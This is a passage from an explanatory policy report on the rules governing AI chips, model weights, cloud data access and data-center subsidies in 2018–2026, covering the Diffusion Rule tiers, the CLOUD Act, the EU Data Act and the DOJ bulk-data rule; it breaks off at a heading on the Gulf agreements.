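The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Earlier controls addressed the danger that even a few advanced chips might reach the Chinese military, while this rule addressed large numbers of chips going to any country, because anyone with enough of them could train a leading model. It required a license to export chips at or above the upper 3A090 limits to every destination, but exempted many sales.

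The exemptions depended on the country. Lawyers and journalists called the three groups "tiers", and Perkins Coie, another law firm, lists their members:

- **Tier 1:** the United States and 18 allies, namely Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.
- **Tier 2:** every country in neither of the other tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number at about 120.
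- **Tier 3:** Macau and the 22 countries of Country Group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

BIS kept the existing near-ban for tier 3. Companies headquartered in tier 1 could buy chips for sites in tier 1 without a license if they first certified in writing that they would not pass the chips on to companies from other tiers or rent them to those companies for training the largest models. The new quantity limits applied mainly to tier 2.

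### How many chips a tier 2 country could have

BIS set the same cap for each tier 2 country, so India and Malta would each have been allowed 790 million TPP in total from 2025 through 2027. That equals about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, a quarter of the number of chips that xAI had in Colossus in March 2025. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a site for 49,900 H100s would need about 70 megawatts.

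Officials would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its cap, then refuse them. Each application had to include a purchase order, so that companies could not reserve part of the cap for chips they had no firm plan to buy. Licenses would usually last one year. BIS could as much as double a country's cap if its government gave the United States security assurances.

Small orders did not count toward the cap. Under the low-volume exception, a buyer outside tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The supplier had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and obtain a certificate that the buyer was within its limit. Another exception let private companies receive chips for development, manufacturing or storage, but not for training models.

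The national cap was high enough for a country to train a very large model. One operator holding all 49,900 chips could have performed 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for controlling a model, in about 23 days at peak speed, or perhaps two months in practice. With only the low-volume allowance, the same training would have taken almost two years at peak speed. BIS expected developers to need much larger clusters by 2027, so a fixed cap would fall further behind the frontier each year.

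### Validated operators

A company that wanted more chips had to become a validated end user. The January rule replaced the 2024 scheme with two kinds of approval. Chips sent to approved operators did not count toward the national cap.

Companies headquartered in tier 1 could apply for universal status, a single approval for data centers anywhere outside tier 3. Companies from tier 1 or tier 2 could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time. Each company with national status had a limit per country that rose almost every quarter until 2027.

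| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| National cap with full security assurances | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, start of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

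BIS set the limits for national validated end users about twelve months behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. It did not give a similar explanation for the 790 million figure.

Operators with universal status could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside tier 1, and no more than 7% in any one tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, an American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could place up to 250,000 in tier 2 countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one. It would have to build in at least four tier 2 countries to use the full 250,000.

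Those 70,000 chips would exceed Malaysia's national cap, so a single American cloud company could have had more computing power there than all Malaysian firms without validated status combined. If the Singaporean company from the first section had wanted 20,000 H100s for its Malaysian data center, buying them under a license would have used 40% of the cap. With national status, the purchase would not have counted against the cap, but the company would have had to open its business to American officials.

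An applicant needed a record of good physical, computer and personnel security, or a credible plan for it, and no ties to the militaries or intelligence services of listed countries. It had to follow the US rules on investment in Chinese technology even if it was not American. It had to stop depending on advanced chips and certain network equipment from tier 3 companies, and report nearly all tier 3 investments in its business. Twice a year it had to account for the chips at each site. National applicants had to name their customers and explain how they would prove that the chips had stayed in the country, for instance by timing signals to secure servers nearby.

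Validated operators needed permission to train models above 10^26 operations outside tier 1, or for customers from outside it. They could still rent out chips for running finished models, even to Chinese companies, because BIS did not want to forbid abroad what it allowed in the United States.

### The control on model weights

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove the developer's safeguards. The weights are a file, so a thief needs to copy them only once. BIS put weights on the control list for the first time, under the new number 4E091.

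The control covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Reaching 10^26 operations would take 10,000 H100s about four months at peak speed. Exporters needed a license for every destination, with a presumption of denial outside tier 1. Companies headquartered in tier 1 could store such weights without a license at their sites anywhere except tier 3, if those sites met security standards. The rule also covered a foreign developer's weights if the developer had trained the model on controlled American chips.

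BIS exempted published weights. It judged that researchers and small companies gained more from open models than adversaries did, and it knew of no open model trained above the threshold. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, to keep the control from becoming pointless. If a company released a stronger open model, the threshold for closed models would rise automatically. The rule did not restrict customers who only sent questions to a model on someone else's servers.

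### Reasons and objections

Drawing on US intelligence assessments, BIS argued that advanced AI models could improve weapons and military planning, help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Developers need thousands of chips to train these models, so controlling the chips was a way to control the models. Chinese companies had already bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was required. A global license requirement would let BIS track where the chips went. It would also delay the spread of each generation of models, so that officials could study the risks before many countries had those models.

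The administration also had a commercial reason. American companies would be able to build abroad, but mostly under American security standards. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

Chipmakers and cloud companies objected that the rule would cost them sales in countries that posed little risk, and that buyers who could not count on American chips would look for Chinese ones. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule the day it came out. The European Commission also protested, because tier 1 included only ten of the EU's 27 members. A German company moving chips from Munich to its own data center in Warsaw would have needed a license or validated status, even though Germany and Poland are both in the EU's single market. Poland and Portugal are NATO members, but the rule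 gave them the same cap as countries with no American alliance.

BIS could answer some of these criticisms by pointing out that Tier 2 countries could double their caps by negotiating, their companies could apply for validated end-user status, and the rule would barely affect small buyers. But the first two options depended on Washington's approval, and the uniform cap took no account of a country's size or its own export controls. Friendly states could fairly complain that they had to earn what others got automatically. The claim that customers would turn to China was weaker in early 2025 because Chinese designers could barely supply their own market, though a cap that ran through 2027 gave them time to increase supply.

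### The rule lapses before it applies

Companies had to decide in early 2025 whether to prepare for a rule that a new president might cancel. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), published ten days after President Trump took office, advised them to start preparing. The law firm expected the concerns behind the rule to keep motivating officials in the new administration.

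On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply and while the comment period was still open, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the new requirements and promised a replacement. The formal repeal took much longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) docket has 67 public comments.

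Gibson Dunn was right that Washington would keep trying to control where AI chips went, but the specific procedures it advised clients to develop were never needed. A company that found out who its customers were, where its chips were and who owned its suppliers would have had useful information under almost any later rule. But if it had also divided its planned sites among four tier 2 countries to stay under 7% in each, it would have spent money to meet a limit that was then dropped.

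The older rules stayed in force, so exports to China and the other listed countries still needed licenses, as did exports to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. But a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could again buy H100s without a license.

### Is computing power a good measure of military risk?

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that these rules are based on the wrong measure. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The mirage is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into it.

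Their first objection is that dangerous systems can be small. Ukraine's army uses models with only a few million parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on computers about a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200. A Chinese dataset called *Zhousidun* is for training software to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Neither application needs anything close to 10^26 operations. A compute threshold misses such systems but covers large models that nobody intends to use as weapons.

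They also point to Chinese developers who trained strong general models, including Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek's R1, on chips that complied with export rules. If better methods can make up for weaker chips, a limit on hardware is a less reliable guide to what a developer can do.

Their other objection is political. Washington has never defined the "weaponization" it wants to prevent, so officials have no fixed standard for judging a threshold, and firms can turn a debate about security into one about sales. *The LLM Mirage* gives the end of the Diffusion Rule as an example. The Commerce Department justified ending the rule by citing the burden on industry and the harm to diplomacy, without discussing which misuse the rule would have prevented. A few months later the administration allowed sales of the H200 to selected customers in China.

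In the rule itself, BIS had defended its use of training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, citing research showing that, for a given design, more compute generally produces a better model. Developers fix a compute budget before they start, so they and the regulator can know in advance whether a model will be covered. BIS accepted that better measures might appear and said it would consider them. It left out models below the threshold because they were already available around the world and a control would have achieved nothing, but it did not claim that they were harmless.

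The examples of small military systems weaken the case for the 2022 rule more than the case for the 2025 rule. In 2022 BIS named autonomous military systems, radar and electronic warfare among the uses it wanted to hinder, and a limit on data-center chips does little to stop a drone from recognizing a tank. In 2025 it was mainly concerned with general models that could help someone design a pathogen or attack a computer network. Compute is a better guide to these models because they are expensive to train.

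DeepSeek is a less convincing example than it seems. The company has said that it trained on H800s, which complied with the 2022 rule only because Nvidia had slowed the links between chips. H800s had the same TPP as the H100, and BIS soon decided that they were too good to sell freely. DeepSeek therefore shows that BIS set its 2022 limits in the wrong place, not that a developer with weak chips could have done as well. Its efficient methods do support the wider point that a fixed number of operations yields more capability each year. BIS's defense holds only "given a fixed model architecture", and developers constantly change their designs.

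A clear definition of weaponization would have made the rescission harder to defend in public, but probably would not have prevented it. The Export Control Reform Act let BIS drop the rule without showing that the danger had passed, just as it had let BIS impose the rule without first publishing a draft. The foreign governments that resented their second-tier status would have resented it under a better definition too.

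Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponization by what a system can do and what its users intend, and regularly testing models on military tasks, taking data and algorithms into account. This could improve the control on model weights, because officials can test a finished model before anyone exports it. It would help much less with chips. When an officer is deciding whether to license a shipment of 20,000 H100s, there is no model to test yet, and the buyer may not know what it will train. The officer can count the chips and check who the buyer is, but has to rely on the buyer's word and later inspections to know how the chips are used.

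## 2018 to 2026: rules on data, cloud customers and foreign access

Data rules depend on whose records a site holds, who can open them, and which courts can give orders to the people who run it. For example, an American company with no foreign shareholders needs no export license to fill a data center in Ohio with Nvidia chips, and CFIUS has nothing to review because it looks at access to data only when a foreigner invests. But if a hospital chain then moves its patient records onto the machines, and the company hires a firm in Shenzhen to maintain the storage software by remote login, the company breaks a federal rule unless it has first taken a prescribed set of security measures.

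### The CLOUD Act and data held abroad

In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over. It argued that the Stored Communications Act, which lets courts order technology companies to disclose customers' messages, did not reach servers abroad. An appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act in March 2018, after the Supreme Court had heard the case but before it ruled. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that the law requires companies to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. The Supreme Court then declared the case moot.

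Investigators still need a warrant, based on probable cause, to read the content of messages. The act never defines "possession, custody, or control", as *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control'* (2019) points out, and many disputes could depend on what those words mean. An American parent that can order its Irish subsidiary to copy a file probably controls the file. It is less clear whether an American firm controls files when it licenses software to an independent German operator and has no login to the servers.

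The act can also reach European providers. According to Global Data Review (2019), US authorities can serve an order on a European provider's American subsidiary, and the order covers data held by the parent if the subsidiary has possession, custody or control of it. An order served on a New York sales office with no access to the parent's Frankfurt servers is therefore much less likely to reach the data there than one served on a subsidiary whose engineers share the parent's administrator accounts.

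The act also lets Washington sign agreements under which each country's police can seek data directly from the other's providers. The United Kingdom and Australia were the first to conclude them, and the EU opened talks in 2019. If obeying a US order would break the law of a country with such an agreement, the provider can ask a US judge to cancel or change the order, as long as the customer is neither American nor living in the United States. Without an agreement, the provider must rely on an older, vaguer doctrine under which judges weigh the two countries' interests.

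### European limits on foreign access

Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court order does not by itself justify sending personal data out of the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. If an American company stores a Munich hospital's records in Frankfurt and receives a US warrant for some of them, it risks a European fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it complies, and a US court can hold it in contempt if it refuses. American prosecutors can avoid this conflict by asking the German authorities for the records under a treaty, but that takes longer.

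It is unclear how often this happens with European public data. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French consent. He said under oath that he could not, but added that such a transfer had never happened.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, extends the protection to non-personal data, such as readings from factory machines and arguably the weights of a trained model. Cloud providers must take technical, legal and organizational measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data where this would conflict with European law. If no treaty covers a foreign order, the provider may comply only if the order meets conditions such as being specific, giving reasons and allowing a court to consider the provider's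 objections. Even then, the provider may hand over only the minimum amount of data. Providers must also publish which country has jurisdiction over their infrastructure. An American judge can still issue an order, so a provider that wants to obey both laws has to build its service so that it cannot access the data.

European governments have tried to turn that idea into criteria for buyers, with mixed success. Clifford Chance's *Strategic AI infrastructure* (2025), a law firm's guide, finds no single legal definition of "AI sovereignty" but describes what customers increasingly expect: European control over administrator access, encryption keys, software updates and tamper-evident logs. France's SecNumCloud certificate goes further by limiting shareholders from outside the EU to 24% of a provider individually and 39% together. An EU-wide certificate, EUCS, has been in preparation since 2020,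 but member states disagreed over whether it should require immunity from foreign law, and it was still unfinished in November 2025.

In October 2025, the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for its own purchases. It grades a service from 0 to 4 under each of eight headings, including legal exposure, data, operations and supply chain. An American company's European service could therefore score well on operations and badly on legal exposure. Any AI data center, whoever runs it, will have difficulty scoring well on supply chain as long as nearly all the best accelerators come from American designers.

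### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

American officials have a similar worry about China. In 2023 researchers at Duke University posed as foreign buyers and bought records on nearly 30,000 US service members from data brokers, for 12 to 32 cents each. The records included home addresses, health conditions and financial details, and the sales were legal. Licata (2026), in *Closing the Front Door*, argues that ordinary privacy law cannot solve the problem because it relies on each person's consent, while the danger comes from the collection as a whole. Removing names does not help much, since location records that show a phone at one address at night and at the Pentagon during the day identify its owner. Licata was a senior official in the Justice Department section that runs the program meant to stop such sales.

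That program rests on an order that President Biden signed in February 2024. The Justice Department published the final rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, in January 2025. Most of it took effect on 8 April, and the remaining duties, such as audits, on 6 October.

The rule restricts dealings with six "countries of concern": China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also restricts dealings with "covered persons", who fall into several groups under the Justice Department's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, the codified text:

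- foreign companies based or organized in a country of concern, or at least 50% owned by such a country or by covered persons
- foreigners who work for such a country or company, or who mainly live in such a country
- anyone the attorney general designates, wherever they are

Chinese citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person. A Chinese citizen living in Ohio counts as a US person, and one living in Paris is covered only if a covered company or government employs her or the attorney general designates her.

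The restrictions apply once the data in all dealings between the same two parties over the preceding twelve months pass a "bulk" threshold.

| Type of data | Threshold: more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 US persons |
| Other "omic" data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 US persons |
| Precise location, to within 1,000 meters | 1,000 US devices |
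| Health data | 10,000 US persons |
| Financial data | 10,000 US persons |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 US persons |

For a mixed dataset, the lowest threshold among its data types applies. Health records on 5,000 people would normally fall below the limit, but adding face scans would put the dataset over the lower limit for that type. Location data from listed government sites, and personal data that a seller markets as belonging to government staff, have no minimum.

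Above the thresholds, US persons may not sell or license the data to covered persons, or give them access to bulk genomic and similar data in any commercial arrangement the rule covers. Other vendor contracts, employment agreements and non-passive investments are "restricted", meaning they are legal under conditions that include security measures written by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

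Under CISA's *Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* (2025), a company must keep an inventory of the systems that handle the data, block connections by default, require multifactor login and store access logs for at least a year. It must also combine methods such as masking, encryption and access controls so that covered persons cannot get data they could read or link to an individual. The company must not store encryption keys with the data or in a country of concern, and covered persons must have no access to the keys.

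### Health records and a Chinese-owned supplier

The company in Ohio has a training set of 60,000 American patients' records, which it processes for the hospital chain. The set is six times the threshold for health data, and the rule covers it even though the names have been removed. Encrypting the files would not exempt it either. The supplier that maintains the storage software has access because it can log in remotely, but a cleaning contractor would not.

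Much depends on how the supplier is organized.

| Supplier | Covered person? |
|---|---|
| Company registered in Shenzhen | Yes |
| Ohio branch of that company | Yes, because a branch is part of the company |
| Singaporean subsidiary, 50% or more Chinese-owned | Yes |
| Singaporean company, 40% Chinese-owned, with no other covered owners | Only if designated |
| Delaware subsidiary, wholly Chinese-owned | Only if designated |

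In the first three cases the contract is a restricted transaction, and the Ohio company must adopt CISA's measures before the supplier starts work. It cannot substitute its own. In one of the Justice Department's examples, a firm stored health data with a covered vendor and used different controls that it considered adequate, which made the contract prohibited. Blocking the supplier from the data doesn't take the contract out of the rule either, because the Justice Department ignores security measures when it decides whether the supplier has access.

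Encryption alone would not be enough during training, because the chips have to work on readable data. The supplier's engineers could send software updates for the company's own staff to install, or test them on a copy of the system filled with invented records. If the records include genetic test results for more than 100 patients, the company cannot use the supplier on that system, even if the engineers would see only encrypted files.

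The Delaware subsidiary is the weak point. CFIUS would treat it as foreign, as it did HieFo, but under the data rule a company organized only in the United States is a US person whoever owns it, until the attorney general designates it. The subsidiary must itself follow the rule, and would breach it by giving engineers in Shenzhen access to the records without CISA's measures. The Ohio company would also be liable if it had set up the contract to get around the rule. But a customer can check where a supplier is registered much more easily than who logs in to its systems.

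If the Ohio company only rented out servers and did not know what the hospital stored on them, it would not be responsible for the hospital's own dealings. A Justice Department fact sheet confirms this for companies that provide platforms or infrastructure. The protection is weaker for a cloud company that specializes in health care, because the department expects it to know what its clients probably store.

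If the trained model can reproduce patients' records when prompted, and the company knows or should know this, licensing it to the supplier's Chinese parent counts as selling the data, which is prohibited.

### How much enforcement there is

A company with restricted transactions needs a written compliance program, an annual independent audit and records that go back ten years. The maximum civil fine is the greater of $377,700, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

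Two accounts from August 2026 disagree about whether the program is being enforced. Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026), lawyers at White & Case, call enforcement "active" in *Act before the notice arrives*. Licata writes that the program has "largely remained inert" since the department published its guidance in April 2025. He reports that the administration requested no money for the program for fiscal 2027, although the department had estimated that the program needed about $15 million a year. By comparison, Congress authorized $150 million a year for the Treasury's program on American investment abroad.

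Licata's account fits the evidence better. He was still urging the Justice Department to bring its first civil cases, and the cases that Anderson and colleagues cite are private lawsuits. Both sides have an interest, since law firms sell compliance advice and Licata wants funding for a program he helped build. But the private suits are a real risk. The plaintiffs rely on a wiretapping law that normally permits interception when one party consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. They argue that breaking the data rule counts as such a purpose. In June 2026 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss one such case, against the advertising exchange Index Exchange. For now, lawsuits by patients are a greater risk to the Ohio company than Justice Department enforcement, but a future administration could still ask for its records.

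### Cloud customers and large training runs

The data rule covers who can see Americans' records, but officials also wanted to know who was renting American computers. In January 2024 BIS proposed that US cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, find out who ultimately owned each customer, and certify their procedures every year. They would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

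The proposal drew partly on a Trump order from January 2021 about foreign hackers who rent American servers, and partly on Biden's Executive Order 14110. BIS had not finalized it when Biden left office. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), an October checklist for American developers, still advises them to check tenants and cloud customers, but refers them to BIS's guidance on suspicious chip sales. For data centers abroad, BIS took up the question again in November 2026 through export licensing. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a supplier must now assume the worst if a data center will not provide information about its customers.

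Executive Order 14110 required owners to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second. It also required anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, to tell the government about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. A cluster at the 10^20 threshold would need about 101,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision, and at peak speed it could reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The two thresholds therefore applied to roughly the same handful of companies.

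The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024 under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from industry. In September 2024 BIS proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### China's rules and Britain's critical infrastructure

China regulates outgoing data more strictly than the United States or the EU. Under the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, operators of critical information infrastructure must store personal and "important" data collected in China inside the country, and they need a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration before sending any of it abroad. Since March 2024, other companies have needed the assessment if they export important data, or if in one year they export the personal data of at least a million people or the sensitive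 data, such as medical records, of at least 10,000 people. Smaller transfers can often go ahead under a standard contract or a certificate.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 has a provision similar to Europe's Article 48 but stricter. Nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval. An American cloud company that ran its own servers in Shanghai could face the same dilemma as in Frankfurt, but with a less forgiving regulator. Amazon and Microsoft have avoided some of this risk by having local partners run their cloud services in China.

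Chinese officials can also review the equipment. In May 2023, after a cybersecurity review, the Cyberspace Administration told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory chip maker. A chip that Washington has approved for sale in China may therefore still be barred from a Chinese data center.

British policy concentrates on keeping data centers running. In September 2024 the government designated them critical national infrastructure, the first new sector since 2015, which gives operators closer contact with the security services and priority help in an emergency. The designation itself imposes no legal duties, but the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025, would require operators to report a serious incident within 24 hours and give a full account within 72 hours. As introduced, the bill covers data centers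 with at least 1 megawatt of computing load, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. According to Clifford Chance, the government is also amending its investment-screening rules to state explicitly that they cover third-party data centers.

### What each protection defeats

Customers who worry about foreign demands for their data can store it locally, choose a local operator, or encrypt it and hold the keys themselves, and each of these measures helps against different demands.

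| Legal demand | Local storage | Local operator | Customer-held keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign order limited to servers in that foreign country | Works | Works only if the servers are local too | Protects content |
| US warrant to an American cloud company | Fails | Works if no American company can reach the data | Protects content, but not account and usage records |
| US warrant to a European provider's American subsidiary | Fails if the subsidiary can reach the data | Works only if the subsidiary cannot reach the data | Protects content, but not account and usage records |
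| Order from the country where the data is | Fails | Fails | Protects content if the customer and keys are elsewhere |
| Order to the customer itself | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Local storage is the easiest to check, and it satisfies localization laws like China's. Under the 2016 Microsoft ruling, storing data outside the United States could have shielded it from US warrants, but the CLOUD Act ended that protection. Local storage can also make data less safe. In March 2026, according to WilmerHale, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. A customer barred from keeping copies abroad could lose all its data in such an attack.

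A local operator gives better protection against American warrants, as long as its control software is independent too. This software, called the control plane, manages the machines and controls who gets access. S&P Global calls it the most sensitive part of a cloud service. A French company whose administrators all work in Lyon gains little protection if an American vendor can still log in to fix faults. S&P Global also says that European providers lack the scale and AI capabilities of the large American platforms, so a customer training a big model may have to choose between independence and capacity.

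Customer-held keys work well for storage and backups, because the provider cannot hand over readable data. They work less well for AI, since training and running a model normally require decrypted data in the provider's machines. A government could order the provider to copy the data at that point while keeping the service running. "Confidential computing", which decrypts data only inside a sealed part of the processor, reduces this risk, but it adds complexity and is not available everywhere. A hospital that wants to train a model on its records under European control would therefore need a local operator whose systems no foreign company can log in to, and could use its own keys for the stored copies.

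Even that hospital would depend on foreign suppliers to keep the service running. S&P Global warns that vendors can suspend or revoke software licenses, either on their own initiative or because their government orders it. If the US government cut off an American vendor's updates, the hospital would still have its records but might lose the use of the system that trains on them.

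## 2025 and 2026: subsidies, permits and compute agreements between states

Many governments do not want to depend on foreign suppliers for the computers their hospitals and armies rely on, so they subsidize domestic data centers and chips. The United States wants these governments to keep buying American technology, so it helps American sellers with diplomacy, financing and faster export licenses. The conditions on this help vary widely. The US government has asked little of companies that build in the United States and much more of Gulf states that want American chips.

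### The July 2025 permitting order

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), an order to speed up federal approvals for large AI data centers. It defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work, enough for about 70,000 H100s by Epoch's rule of thumb. The order also covers power lines, gas turbines, transformers, chips and network switches, along with the factories that make them.

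A project qualifies if it meets any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of load
- it protects national security
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it

The last two tests have no minimum size, so officials can bring in almost any project they consider important.

Qualifying projects can get loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which the government promises to buy some of what a project produces. The order also loosens environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, agencies must study the effects of "major federal actions", which can include funding a private project. The order tells agencies to presume that federal aid below half of a project's total cost is not a major federal action. A $900 million federal loan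 for a $2 billion data center could therefore go ahead without itself triggering a study. For endangered species, agencies are to hold one consultation on common construction work over the next ten years, instead of one for each project.

President Trump's order directs the departments of the interior and energy to offer federal sites, and the Defense Department may lease land on military bases through competitive bidding. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites in the same month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. President Biden had also offered federal land, in an order of January 2025, but he required developers to match their electricity use with new clean power. Trump's order revoked Biden's and set no such condition. It gives developers no rights they could enforce in court, and the funding depends on what Congress appropriates.

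### What states can hold up

A data center on private land often needs few federal permits. Its developer depends much more on the county that zones the land, the utility that supplies the power and the state commission that regulates the utility. States have competed for these projects with tax breaks, and Virginia, the largest market, exempts data-center equipment from sales tax. But states also have to deal with the effects on electricity bills and the grid, and some have begun to set their own conditions.

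Ohio's utility commission decided in July 2025 that new large data centers in one utility's territory must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less. Developers had been requesting far more power than they were likely to need, and other customers might have had to pay for the unused lines. Texas passed a law in June 2025 that requires customers needing 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for a connection study, disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state, and accept supply cuts during a grid emergency.

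In August 2026 Texas went further and paused grid approvals. The federal order does not help a developer waiting for approval there, because most of Texas has its own grid, which is largely outside federal regulators' control. The developer could generate power on site, but would need turbines, which other data centers are also trying to buy. *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*, an overview by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes growing calls for moratoriums on new data centers, often over energy and water. State decisions about power may well matter more to an American developer than anything in the July order.

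### Federal shares in chip makers

The government has also become a shareholder in Intel, the only American company that both designs advanced processors and makes them in its own plants. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 433.3 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, about 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. In effect this turned a subsidy into a purchase, because Intel had already won nearly all of the money as grants: $5.7 billion under the CHIPS Act and $3.2 billion for a program to make secure chips for the military.

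The government did not take a seat on Intel's board, and it agreed to vote with the board in most cases. The stake looks much like the passive investments that let some sovereign wealth funds avoid a CFIUS review. The government also received a warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its manufacturing business falls below 51%. The warrant makes it more expensive for Intel to sell its factories, which officials want to keep American-owned.

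Taxpayers gain if Intel's shares rise, which a plain grant would not have offered. But the deal also ended the clauses that let the government reclaim earlier grants or share in Intel's profits. A shareholder with few votes has less power to make a company build a particular plant than an agency that pays in installments as the work progresses. The Commerce Department also has a conflict of interest, because it now holds shares in one chip company while it writes export rules for all of them. The department also charges for some chip sales to China.

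### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The department's International Trade Administration published the terms in April 2026 in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing group of companies with a package that it can offer to many countries, even if it has no buyer yet.

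Each package has to cover five layers:

1. chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. systems for preparing and labeling data
3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
5. applications, for example in health care or government

One American company, the "anchor member", leads the group and answers to the department. The government presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware layer comes from US manufacturing, including parts, assembly and related services. That share could be hard to reach while Taiwan packages nearly all advanced chips, but the department can accept packages that fall short.

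The ownership rules are firmer. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in, or majority-owned from, a "country of concern" such as China. Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company behind an AI model, except that an American company may adapt and support a foreign model with published weights if the model is not Chinese. A foreign company may lead the hardware or model layer as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its own country and if the department finds this to be in the American national interest. With that approval, a French developer could supply the model for a French package that ran on American chips, but not for one that the consortium sold to Brazil.

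Under the notice, selected groups may get introductions to foreign governments, priority in export licensing and referrals to federal lenders, but no license, loan or sale is guaranteed. According to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, selection gives access to government support and is not an export contract.

The Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). A Commerce official said this was three times the department's estimate, and officials worried about a lack of staff, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. The department had planned to check each proposal within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days,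 so applicants who filed on the last day, 30 June, would have had an answer by about 19 September.

On 16 November, the department chose the first 33 consortia for what it now calls the American SI Exports Program (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Some companies lead several consortia, so there are only 19 anchor members. From 30 November, companies could also apply for support for a single deal without offering all five layers, which should suit smaller firms. Three days after the first selection, BIS tightened its rules on chips for foreign data centers, so the selected consortia get priority in a licensing system that has just become more demanding.

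### The Gulf agreements, 2024 to 2026

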